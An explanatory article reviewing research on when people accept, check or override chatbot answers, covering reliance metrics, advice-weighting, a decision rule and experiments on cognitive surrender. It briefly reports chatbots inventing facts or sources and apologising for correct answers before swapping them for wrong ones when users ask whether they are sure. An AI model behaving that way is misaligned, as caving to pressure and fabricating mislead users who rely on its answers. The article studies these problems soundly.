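# When people accept and when they override chatbot answers: familiarity, recency and source credibility

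## What it means to rely on a chatbot's answer

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, is a program that replies in ordinary sentences to questions people type. Suppose someone asks one when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and it replies 1932. The user can accept the answer and write it down, check it first by opening a web page or asking a friend from Sydney, or override it and keep believing that the bridge opened in the 1920s. Here the chatbot is right and overriding it would be a mistake, but nothing in the reply proves that.

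Many people now face this choice. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. They found that 49% of adults use chatbots and 42% search for information with them (86% of chatbot users). Sixty percent read the AI summaries that search engines show above their results, so at least one adult in ten reads these summaries but doesn't use chatbots.

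### Where the answer comes from

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can produce text. As Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, the model assigns a probability to each word that might come next, given the words so far, and builds a reply by predicting one word after another. The probabilities come from the training text, most of which is from the web. That text contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the training cutoff, so a bridge that opened in 1932 appears in a great many training documents, while one that opened last month appears in none.

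Web retrieval partly fills this gap. The system finds web pages that match the question, adds their text to what the user typed, and has the model write its answer from the combined text. The answer can then include recent facts and links to pages.

Neither route guarantees a true answer. Sadeddine and colleagues list invented facts, faulty reasoning and common misconceptions among the errors of LLMs. With retrieval, a chatbot may also cite a page that merely repeats the original source, attach an invented claim to a real source, or invent the source. These errors are hard to see. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model puts fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else. For example, "The bridge opened in 1937" would read as smoothly as the correct sentence.

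Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu conclude in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, that people often treat an answer's fluency, length and speed as signs of its accuracy. They also warn against checking an answer by asking the chatbot whether it is sure, because models sometimes apologized for a correct answer and replaced it with a wrong one.

### Trust and reliance

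Reliance is the behavior of acting on a chatbot's answer or adopting it, while trust is an attitude, the belief that the chatbot will give good answers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, explain the difference with the example of a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on a system for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as saving time.

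How much people say they rely on an AI system is only loosely related to how often they follow its recommendations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between the two, so self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behavior. Many people also evidently use chatbots they know to be fallible. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

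A trust rating does not measure how often people accept a chatbot's answers, or whether they accept the *right* ones. The same is true of surveys that rank chatbots against search engines or newspapers by trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people accept the right answers and concluded that trust ratings cannot show this, since people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

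### Four outcomes

An answer is right or wrong, and the user ends up accepting or rejecting it. (Checking only postpones the decision.) That gives four outcomes:

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Correct reliance on the chatbot | Underreliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct reliance on oneself, if the user's own answer is right |

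Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. According to Passi and colleagues, people overrely when they overrate the system or underrate themselves, and underrely when they do the reverse. Researchers study overreliance more often. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance specifically and 8 measured underreliance.

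Researchers disagree about whether accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake. Passi and colleagues discuss a case from earlier work in which a person is right 60% of the time on a task and an AI system is right 99.999% of the time. The person, unsure of the answer, accepts the system's answer on the one occasion when it is wrong. This counts as overreliance if judged by the outcome, but it was sensible given what the person could expect. Judging by expectation seems fairer to the person, but it requires knowing how accurate the system is on that kind of question, which users rarely do, and it doesn't help count the false beliefs people pick up. Most experiments measure overreliance by outcome, so their figures include some wrong answers that people accepted reasonably.

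The table also classes each answer as wholly right or wholly wrong. This works for a single fact, such as the year a bridge opened, but less well for a four-paragraph explanation of why the bridge took so long to build, since a user might sensibly accept three paragraphs and doubt the last.

### Agreement with right and wrong answers

The simplest way to measure reliance is to show people chatbot answers known to be right or wrong and count how often their final answers match the chatbot's. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people in the US eight hard medical questions with factual answers. All had a degree and had used LLMs, and none worked in medicine. The researchers generated the chatbot's answers beforehand and chose them so that four were right and four wrong. Among the 48 participants who saw the answers with no uncertainty marked, final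 answers matched the chatbot's 82.0% of the time when it was right and 47.2% of the time when it was wrong.

The 35-point gap means that these people, who had links and a search panel, could tell good answers from bad ones to some extent. Their answers matched 47% of the chatbot's wrong answers, but this doesn't show that the chatbot misled them each time. Each question had two possible answers, so someone who ignored the chatbot and tossed a coin would have matched its wrong answers half the time. Without a record of what people thought beforehand, nobody can separate those whom the chatbot persuaded from those who already held the same wrong view.

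The design may also make participants warier than they are at home. To get enough wrong answers to study, researchers usually make the system wrong far more often than it would be on everyday questions, and some participants may notice.

### Switching from a first answer

Researchers can measure reliance by asking people for an answer before and after they see the chatbot's. Psychologists used this procedure to study human advice long before chatbots existed, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review follow it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains that recording a person's unaided judgment lets researchers compare the final result with what the person or the system would have achieved alone.

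Reliance can be measured only when the user's first answer differs from the chatbot's. If the user already thought 1932 and the chatbot gives 1932, a final answer of 1932 doesn't show whether the user relied on the chatbot, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out. Schemmer and colleagues therefore drop cases where the user's first answer matches the chatbot's and compute two rates from the rest, which they call "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance". Plainer names are the correction rate and the resistance rate.

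The *correction rate* is the share of cases in which the user switched to the right answer, out of all cases where the user was wrong at first and the chatbot was right.

The *resistance rate* is the share of cases in which the user kept the right answer, out of all cases where the user was right and the chatbot was wrong.

Take an invented set of 100 yes-or-no questions, on which the user's first answer is right 60 times and the chatbot's answer 70 times:

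| User's first answer | Chatbot's answer | Questions | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | Keeps the answer every time |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Moves to the right answer on 18, stays wrong on 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Keeps the right answer on 15, moves to the wrong one on 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Stays wrong every time |

The correction rate is 18 out of 30, or 60%. The resistance rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The user finishes with 40 + 18 + 15 = 73 right answers, more than either the user (60) or the chatbot (70) would have had alone.

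Agreement for the same user is how often their final answer matches the chatbot's. The two match on 58 of the chatbot's 70 right answers (83%) and 15 of its 30 wrong ones (50%), not far from what Villavicencio and colleagues observed. But the user changed their mind in only 5 of the 15 matches with a wrong answer. In the other 10, they had already given the same wrong answer themselves.

Another user could produce the same agreement figures with different first answers. Suppose this person starts out wrong on 42 of the questions that the chatbot gets right and switches to the chatbot's answer on 30 of them, a correction rate of 71%. On the questions that the chatbot gets wrong, the person starts out right on 25 and keeps the right answer on 15, a resistance rate of 60%. The person still agrees with the chatbot on 58 of its 70 right answers and 15 of its 30 wrong ones, and the final score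 is still 73. But this user changed 40 answers, while the other user changed 23. Measuring how often a chatbot changes people's answers therefore requires a record of their first answers.

The choice of measure changes what counts as overreliance. The original user has 15 cases if we count every final answer that matches a wrong chatbot answer, but 5 if we count only changes from a right answer to a wrong one. Raees and Papangelis found the field evenly split, with ten studies using the broader measure and ten following Schemmer and colleagues. Percentages from the two groups are not comparable, though they often have the same name.

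Data on how often people actually switch answers also need careful reading. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with the verdict of an AI classifier (not a chatbot) that was right on half the reviews. Those who saw only the verdict moved to right advice 29.6% of the time (the correction rate) and resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time (the resistance rate). They therefore gave in to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they moved to right advice. This looks like stubbornness, though Schemmer and colleagues took the high resistance rate as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. When the system also highlighted the words behind its verdict, people showed some discernment, moving to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time.

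Neither rate means much alone, because someone who always adopts the chatbot's answer has a correction rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero. A change to a system can also raise one rate and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people better at accepting correct advice and worse at resisting wrong advice.

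Switching has blind spots of its own. It leaves out cases where the chatbot confirms a mistaken belief and the user comes away surer of it. It also forces a first answer out of people who have none. Someone who knows nothing about Australian bridges would, outside the laboratory, suspend judgment and ask; in the experiment that person must guess, and dropping a guess is not the same as giving up a belief. (For numerical answers researchers can also measure *how far* people move, which is the weight they give to advice.)

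Ibrahim and colleagues object more broadly that conversations with a chatbot run over many turns, its replies contain many claims, and there may be no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects the advice. This objection is weaker for short factual questions, and researchers have partly addressed it for longer replies. *Is That Clear?* (2026), for example, recorded whether participants chose to use a response unchanged and which of its three paragraphs they wanted to alter.

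### Records of checking

Agreement and switching capture only the final decision. To see whether people checked an answer before deciding, researchers log whether they open its links or run searches, and how long they spend before moving on. The logs tend to show little activity. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users of several chatbots hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform. ChatGPT users hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%.

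A user who already knows the answer has no reason to click a link, so a low click rate doesn't prove overreliance. Click logs also don't show whether a user read the page, and they miss searches made on a separate phone. Users can also check answers less without accepting them more often. When Villavicencio and colleagues displayed the chatbot's uncertainty about each step of its reasoning, participants opened fewer links and ran fewer searches than those who saw plain answers, but they agreed with the chatbot no more often.

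Even a thorough check may fail. One participant in that experiment reported carefully verifying the answers through web searches and feeling very confident, but got half the questions wrong.

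## Choosing between accepting, checking and overriding

Most psychological experiments on advice concern numbers. A participant estimates how many calories an orange contains, say, then sees someone else's estimate and may revise. The *weight of advice* is the distance the participant moves toward the adviser, as a share of the gap between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

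Someone who first estimates 40 calories, sees advice of 60 and settles on 46 has moved 6 of the 20 calories toward the advice, a weight of 0.30. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it.

### Overweighting one's own view

In three studies reported in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people give advice less weight than their own opinions, a tendency they called egocentric discounting. They also found that advisers' reputations form quickly and may be easier to lose than to gain.

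Many later experiments had similar results. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The true average may be lower, because the meta-analysis found signs of publication bias and researchers usually score a move *away* from the advice as zero.

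The usual benchmark for the weight given to advice is 0.5. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is the best guess because the errors partly cancel. With a weight of *w* on advice, the expected squared error is (1 − *w*)² + *w*² times that of one estimate alone. The error is therefore 50% as large at a weight of 0.5 and 58% as large at 0.3, so someone who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice gets most of the benefit of averaging.

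But an average weight of 0.3 need not mean that people always move 30% of the way toward the advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that the average may come from a mixture of strategies, and *Seeking advice* reports that people combine their estimate with the advice in only some cases. Someone who ignores advice half the time and moves 60% of the way the other half also averages 0.3, but is left with 76% of the error.

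Researchers have proposed several explanations for the discounting. Yaniv (2012) points out that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. A chatbot usually gives reasons with its answer, which may narrow this gap. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* adds anchoring, in which people start from their first estimate and adjust too little. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* proposes instead that discounting looks like a mistake only in the laboratory, because people are used to a world where trusting too much can do serious harm.

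People discount advice even when they know that the adviser is as accurate as they are, so they don't do it only because they think they are better. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, tested this with 89 people who judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The advisers were openly artificial and, on average, as accurate as the participants, who learned the right answer after every trial. In the first experiment, participants estimated their own accuracy at 55% and the advisers' at 56%, yet they gave the advice a weight of only 0.36. In the second, the researchers told them both accuracies in advance, and the weight was 0.35. Fear of a dishonest adviser doesn't explain these results well either, although people could carry a habit of caution into the laboratory.

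### A rule for yes/no questions

When a person and a chatbot disagree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened before 1930, there is no answer in between, so the person has to accept the chatbot's answer, override it or check. Ibrahim and colleagues describe earlier models in which reliance depends on how likely the AI seems to be right, how likely users feel they are to be right, and what is at stake. Adding the time and effort of checking gives a simple rule for choosing among the three options.

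Let *h* be the probability that the person is right and *m* the probability that the chatbot is right, both judged before the two answers are compared. On a yes/no question where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the chatbot is right and the person wrong with probability *m*(1 − *h*), and the reverse happens with probability *h*(1 − *m*). The probability that the chatbot is right, given that they disagree, is therefore

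*p* = *m*(1 − *h*) / [*m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)]

This is above one half whenever *m* is greater than *h*. A person who doesn't check should go with whichever answer is more likely, and will be wrong with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*), the smaller of the two chances. A perfect check removes that risk, so if a right answer is worth *V* more than a wrong one, the check gains *V* × min(*p*, 1 − *p*) on average. Checking is worthwhile if that gain exceeds the time and effort it takes, *c*.

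Suppose the chatbot is right 85% of the time, a right answer is worth £10, and a check costs £2.50 in time and effort. The best choice then depends on how much the person knows:

| Chance that the person is right (*h*) | Chance that the chatbot is right, given disagreement (*p*) | Gain from a check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.85 | £1.50 | Accept |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | £5.00 | Check |
| 0.95 | 0.23 | £2.30 | Override |

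The person in the first row is guessing, so their disagreement doesn't change the 85% chance that the chatbot is right. With these numbers, people should accept its answer if *h* is below about 0.65, override it if *h* is above about 0.94, and check it in between.

The middle row is perhaps the least intuitive. This person was 85% sure, but disagreement from an equally reliable chatbot should lower their confidence to 50%. The same would be true if both were right 95% of the time, because when two equally reliable parties disagree, either is equally likely to be right. A check is then worth the most it can be, which is £5. Someone who overweights their own view may remain 85% sure after seeing the chatbot's answer, value the check at only £1.50, and override.

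### Two mistakes

People have to estimate *h* and *m*, and errors in either lead to bad choices even if they follow the rule perfectly.

A novice who is guessing (*h* = 0.5) might assume that the chatbot is right 85% of the time when it is right only 60% of the time on this topic. The novice would then value a check at £1.50, less than its £2.50 cost, and accept the answer without checking. But the chatbot has a 40% chance of being wrong, so the check is worth £4, and skipping it loses the novice £1.50 on average.

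Someone who thinks they are 95% likely to be right, but is right only 60% of the time, will override the chatbot that is right 85% of the time. When the two disagree, the chatbot is right about 79% of the time, so overriding earns £2.09 on average, while accepting would have earned £7.91. A check would be worth only £2.09, less than it costs, so this person should have accepted the chatbot's answer.

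This second mistake is realistic. In the first experiment by Zonca and colleagues, participants were on average 69% confident in their unaided answers but right only 46% of the time. Telling people their own accuracy narrowed the gap to 63% confidence against 47% accuracy. The more overconfident participants also discounted advice more heavily. However, they were judging moving dots, and people's confidence in their factual knowledge may be better or worse calibrated.

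### Where the rule is too simple

The formula for *p* assumes independent errors, but a chatbot learns from text that people wrote, including their misconceptions. Shared errors make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. With *h* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.85, an answer that both give would be right 89% of the time if errors were independent. If both are wrong on 10% of questions instead of the 6% expected by chance, this falls to 85%, no better than the chatbot alone. When they disagree, however, the more reliable party is even more likely to be right, with the chatbot right 86% of the time instead of 79%.

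People can become much more likely to stick with a wrong answer when an AI gives the same one. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which teams of experienced trivia players answered first and then saw answers from two AI teammates. Over 1,440 decisions, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take up a correct AI answer and dropped a right answer for a wrong AI one 1.7% of the time. But when one of the AIs had given the same wrong answer as the team, the teams missed 64.5% of their opportunities to take up a correct one.

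Having more than two possible answers also changes the calculation, because the person and the chatbot can both be wrong and still disagree. In the earlier example of a person guessing with *h* = 0.5 and a chatbot with *m* = 0.85, if their wrong answers never coincide, the chatbot is right in 74% of disagreements, the person in 13%, and neither in the remaining 13%. A check that finds the right answer is then worth £2.61, just enough to justify its cost, whereas on a yes/no question the same person should accept the chatbot's answer.

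Real checks are also imperfect. If a person follows a check that gives the right verdict with probability *r*, the gain is *V* × (*r* − max(*p*, 1 − *p*)), where max is the larger of the two chances. In the middle row of the table, a check that is right 90% of the time is worth £4, but one that is right 70% of the time is worth £2, which is too little to justify checking. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a study of people using web search and chat, found no significant correlation between using a verification tactic and answering correctly. The most common tactic was judging whether the information seemed trustworthy, which is hardly a check in the sense used here. People may also check most on the questions they find hardest, which would hide some of the benefit.

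People can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who looks for an error in an AI draft and has no answer of their own to compare it with. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, and missing it results in a loss of ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. By Lijo's formula, the worker should spend about 12 minutes checking if 10% of drafts contain an error, and less than a minute if 1% do.

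In this model, when the AI's error rate is 10%, a worker loses more time by underestimating that rate than by overestimating it by the same factor. A worker who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but loses about 33 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. A worker who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers, not people. A reviewer with the true error rate let no wrong figures through, while one given a rate ten times too low let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs.

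### Do people weigh costs and benefits?

The best direct evidence that people respond to the effort these choices require comes from maze experiments. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests.

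When people saw only the suggested exit, they overrelied more on medium mazes than on easy ones. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, this route passed through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference on easy and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on hard ones, where it saved the most effort. Written directions ("left, up, right...") took more work to follow and were no better than no explanation. In an exploratory test with 15 participants, the route changed color after crossing a wall, and no one accepted a wrong suggestion.

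In the fourth study, people solved hard mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and they overrelied less when the bonus was higher. In the rule's terms, the higher bonus raised *V* and the highlighting lowered *c*, and both changed behavior in the expected direction. The effect of maze size is harder to interpret, because checking takes more effort in a larger maze and people are also less likely to solve it correctly by themselves.

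These results show that overreliance is partly a response to effort and reward, but not that people check as much as they should. In a maze, people can see that a suggested route is wrong if it goes through a wall, but a fluent explanation of the false claim that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1937 has no such visible flaw. A chatbot's explanation may therefore do little to make its answer easier to check.

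*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports interviews and comments in which chatbot users said they checked answers when mistakes would matter, such as in a university essay. One user considered the possible impact of a wrong answer, their own ability to assess the answer and whether it seemed logical, which comes close to the rule. But 11% said they didn't verify answers at all.

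The evidence on behavior is more mixed. When Villavicencio and colleagues showed an uncertainty rating for the chatbot's answer as a whole, people checked right answers less than wrong ones, as they should if the rating was informative about *m*. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that whether people checked a chatbot's answer depended most on their general tendency to check, which varied between people but held across contexts. Those who trusted the chatbot more were also less likely to consult other sources.

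A fixed habit could still be reasonable if deciding whether to check each answer takes as much effort as checking it. But some people may adopt an answer without weighing whether to check it, which some researchers call cognitive surrender. Others may check more than is worthwhile. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) cites psychological research in which participants put accuracy ahead of speed even when the rewards favored speed. It also argues that judging whether people overrely on a system requires first working out how much checking would be best.

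*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* distinguishes between accepting an AI's answers too often or too rarely overall and accepting them on the wrong questions. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the person's answer and the AI's whenever they differ. Suppose a person and a chatbot disagree on 50 yes/no questions and the chatbot is right on 30 of them. Someone who accepts 30 of its answers at random will get 26 questions right on average, while someone who always accepts will get 30. Accepting the chatbot's answers as often as they are right therefore helps little unless the person can tell which ones are right.

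This suggests that people might judge better when to rely on an answer if they had help comparing *h* and *m* on each question. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Who Should I Trust*, with a task in which people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They used each participant's earlier predictions to model how that person decided, let the participant correct the model, and then used it to estimate how likely the participant was to be right on each new case. They didn't ask participants how confident they were, because people's confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy.

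In an experiment with 293 people, some saw this estimate beside the AI's chance of being right. For others, the system used the comparison to change how it presented its advice. People relied on the AI more appropriately with both approaches than when they saw only the AI's confidence, especially when the AI was wrong. The method needs similar cases with known answers, which someone asking a chatbot a one-off question about a bridge doesn't have.

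## Why people accept answers on unfamiliar topics

Suppose someone who knows nothing about bridge building asks a chatbot which firm built the Sydney Harbour Bridge, and it replies Dorman Long, an engineering company from Middlesbrough. That is correct, but the person can't tell. On a familiar topic, a wrong answer often conflicts with something the person already believes, which gives them a reason to doubt it. This person had no firm in mind, so the answer conflicts with nothing they believe. They can still judge whether it sounds reasonable, but a wrong answer such as Sir William Arrol & Co., the Glasgow firm that built the Forth Bridge, would sound reasonable too.

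The reply also changes what the person can say if someone else asks the same question. Before, the honest response was "I don't know". Psychologists call this suspending judgment, or declining to answer because one doesn't know enough. Now, saying "I don't know" would mean holding back an answer that is probably right.

### Judging by how an answer sounds

Some of the first chatbot users described judging answers this way. For *How does AI chat change search behaviors?*, Capra and Arguello (2023) watched 10 university students look things up in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, on a page with a search engine on one side and a chatbot on the other. The students had up to 20 minutes for each of three topics: osmosis and diffusion, ways to compare stocks, and the causes of income disparity in the US. The chatbot gave no links to its sources.

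Several students found the chatbot most useful on topics they knew little about, because it spared them from sifting through search results they couldn't evaluate. When the researchers asked whether they trusted it, several based their answers on how plausible it sounded. One said that "nothing sounded absolutely absurd or crazy", and another said that the answers made sense and seemed true.

But unfamiliarity made other students more careful. One thought they should check the chatbot's answers about stocks because they knew nothing about the subject, but was less worried about the other two topics, where the chatbot agreed with what they already knew. Another found the chatbot easier to trust when it confirmed something they had worked out, and wanted other sources for anything new. But people don't always do what they intend, and a student who was running out of time on the stock task began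 pasting the chatbot's answers into their notes.

Capra and Arguello also worried about people who know a little about a topic. If a chatbot lists three causes of income disparity and the reader recognizes two, the reader may assume that the third is true. They called this trust transference but didn't test it. Their evidence is also thin overall, because they interviewed only 10 people and one author analyzed the interviews in less than a week.

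*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured how well people can judge answers they cannot verify. The participants were high school graduates, and the problems came from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough mathematics and science to follow an explanation, but not enough to solve the problems. Each saw eight problems with an AI answer, four of them answered wrongly, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

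People who saw only the answers judged 53.8% of them correctly, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. They accepted about 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones. People who also saw an explanation supporting each answer accepted 75% of the right answers and about 58% of the wrong ones. Another group saw arguments for and against each answer, including objections they did not know enough to raise themselves. They accepted no more answers than the first group, but judged 60.4% correctly. These differences are rough estimates because each group had only 25 people.

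These participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, but they still rejected many. This may be partly because the researchers asked them whether each answer was correct, which invites doubt. People who simply want to know something may never ask themselves that question. Right and wrong answers also get similar ratings outside exam problems. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people who read chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63.

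### Giving up "I don't know"

Most experiments on reliance require participants to answer, so they can't show whether a chatbot stops people from admitting ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline to answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Only some participants could see answers from an LLM.

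The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent answers. They wanted its advice to be wrong because, if it were right, a drop in "I don't know" responses could simply mean that people were sensibly using a reliable tool.

In the first experiment, participants could send each question to the live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. From the second experiment on, participants saw one of three answers the researchers had recorded from the model. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions people declined to answer and the share they got right.

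| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (AI answer shown unasked) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (AI answer shown unasked) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

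In every version, people almost stopped answering "I don't know" when an AI answer was available. People with the AI were also much more confident in Experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence. When no money was at stake, their average rating was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without the AI.

Many participants seem to have copied the AI's suggestions. When no money was at stake, people with the AI scored between 7% and 11%. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored between 6% and 11%, because a few of the recorded answers happened to match the researchers' list of acceptable ones (one gave the turtle in *Momo* as green, which counted as right). The exact score depends on how strictly the coders marked a partly right answer about the uniform.

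The AI filled gaps in people's knowledge, but it also replaced right answers they would have given on their own. In Experiment 3 without money, people who worked alone declined 32% of the questions, got 28% right and got 41% wrong. People with the AI got 88% wrong. Of that 47-point rise, 30 points correspond to questions people would have declined and 17 points to questions they would have got right. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that some participants gave up answers they knew or could have reached. Some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses, since "red" or "white" was enough for the uniform question. Still, lacking an answer of their own accounts for only about two-thirds of the rise in people's wrong answers.

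### What money changed

Without money at stake, participants had little reason to decline to answer, because a wrong answer cost them nothing. The payment gave them a reason, because if a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, answering makes money on average only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

In Experiment 2, paid participants averaged 37.7% confidence without the AI and 73.5% with it. If people with the AI really were that confident, they were right to answer, and their mistake was being so confident. That mistake was also fairly expensive, since under the payment rule people in Experiment 3 would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI, compared with about 3 cents without it.

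The payment did make people more careful. In Experiment 3, where a reminder of the rule appeared with every question, people asked for the AI's answer on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, got more questions right and declined slightly more often. In Experiment 2, which explained the rule only once, the payment had no clear effect on how often people declined. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would do less to encourage "I don't know" when an AI answer was available, but none of the three experiments supported this. People with the AI declined a little more often when paid, though they very rarely declined without payment.

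In Experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, much as an AI summary appears above search results. The share of declined questions still fell from 35% to 1% without money and from 39% to 7% with it. Nobody in Experiment 4 chose to consult the AI, so the drop can't be explained by people having already decided to use its answer when they consulted it.

The experiments don't establish why people stop saying "I don't know." Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people may trust the AI, that having an answer ready may make committing to one seem easier, or that a fluent reply may cut short the uncertainty that would otherwise make them pause. If the cause is trust, showing people the AI's mistakes should help, but if the cause is the convenience of a ready answer, it may not.

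### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it *cognitive surrender* when a person adopts an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning, as when using a calculator. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, used seven puzzles, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

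In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the right answer or the intuitive wrong one, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to ChatGPT solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. People with access were also more confident overall (77.0% against 65.3%), although about half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

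The 79.8% figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT changed people's minds, because the researchers didn't record first answers and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong anyway. People who followed a wrong answer may also have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, so following it doesn't prove that they accepted it without scrutiny.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit for each puzzle made people less accurate but barely changed how often they followed wrong answers (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without). Rewards and feedback had a larger effect in the third experiment. Some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They overrode 42.3% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2%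 against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Because the same people got both the rewards and the feedback, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to follow them.

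These were reasoning problems, though, which contain everything needed to check the answer. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, which is too much. Shaw and Nave's participants often failed to make such checks, which required only thought. Someone asked about the color of a uniform in a film they haven't seen can't check an answer that way and has to look elsewhere. The puzzles therefore provide good evidence that people can accept answers with little scrutiny, but weaker evidence of what happens when people lack knowledge.

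### When deferring makes sense

In both sets of experiments, the researchers made the AI wrong far more often than people would normally expect, which affects how to interpret the results. Under the rule for choosing between accepting, checking and overriding, a person who can only guess should accept the answer of a chatbot that is usually right, unless checking it takes little effort. Shaw and Nave similarly write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy when the system is better than the person.

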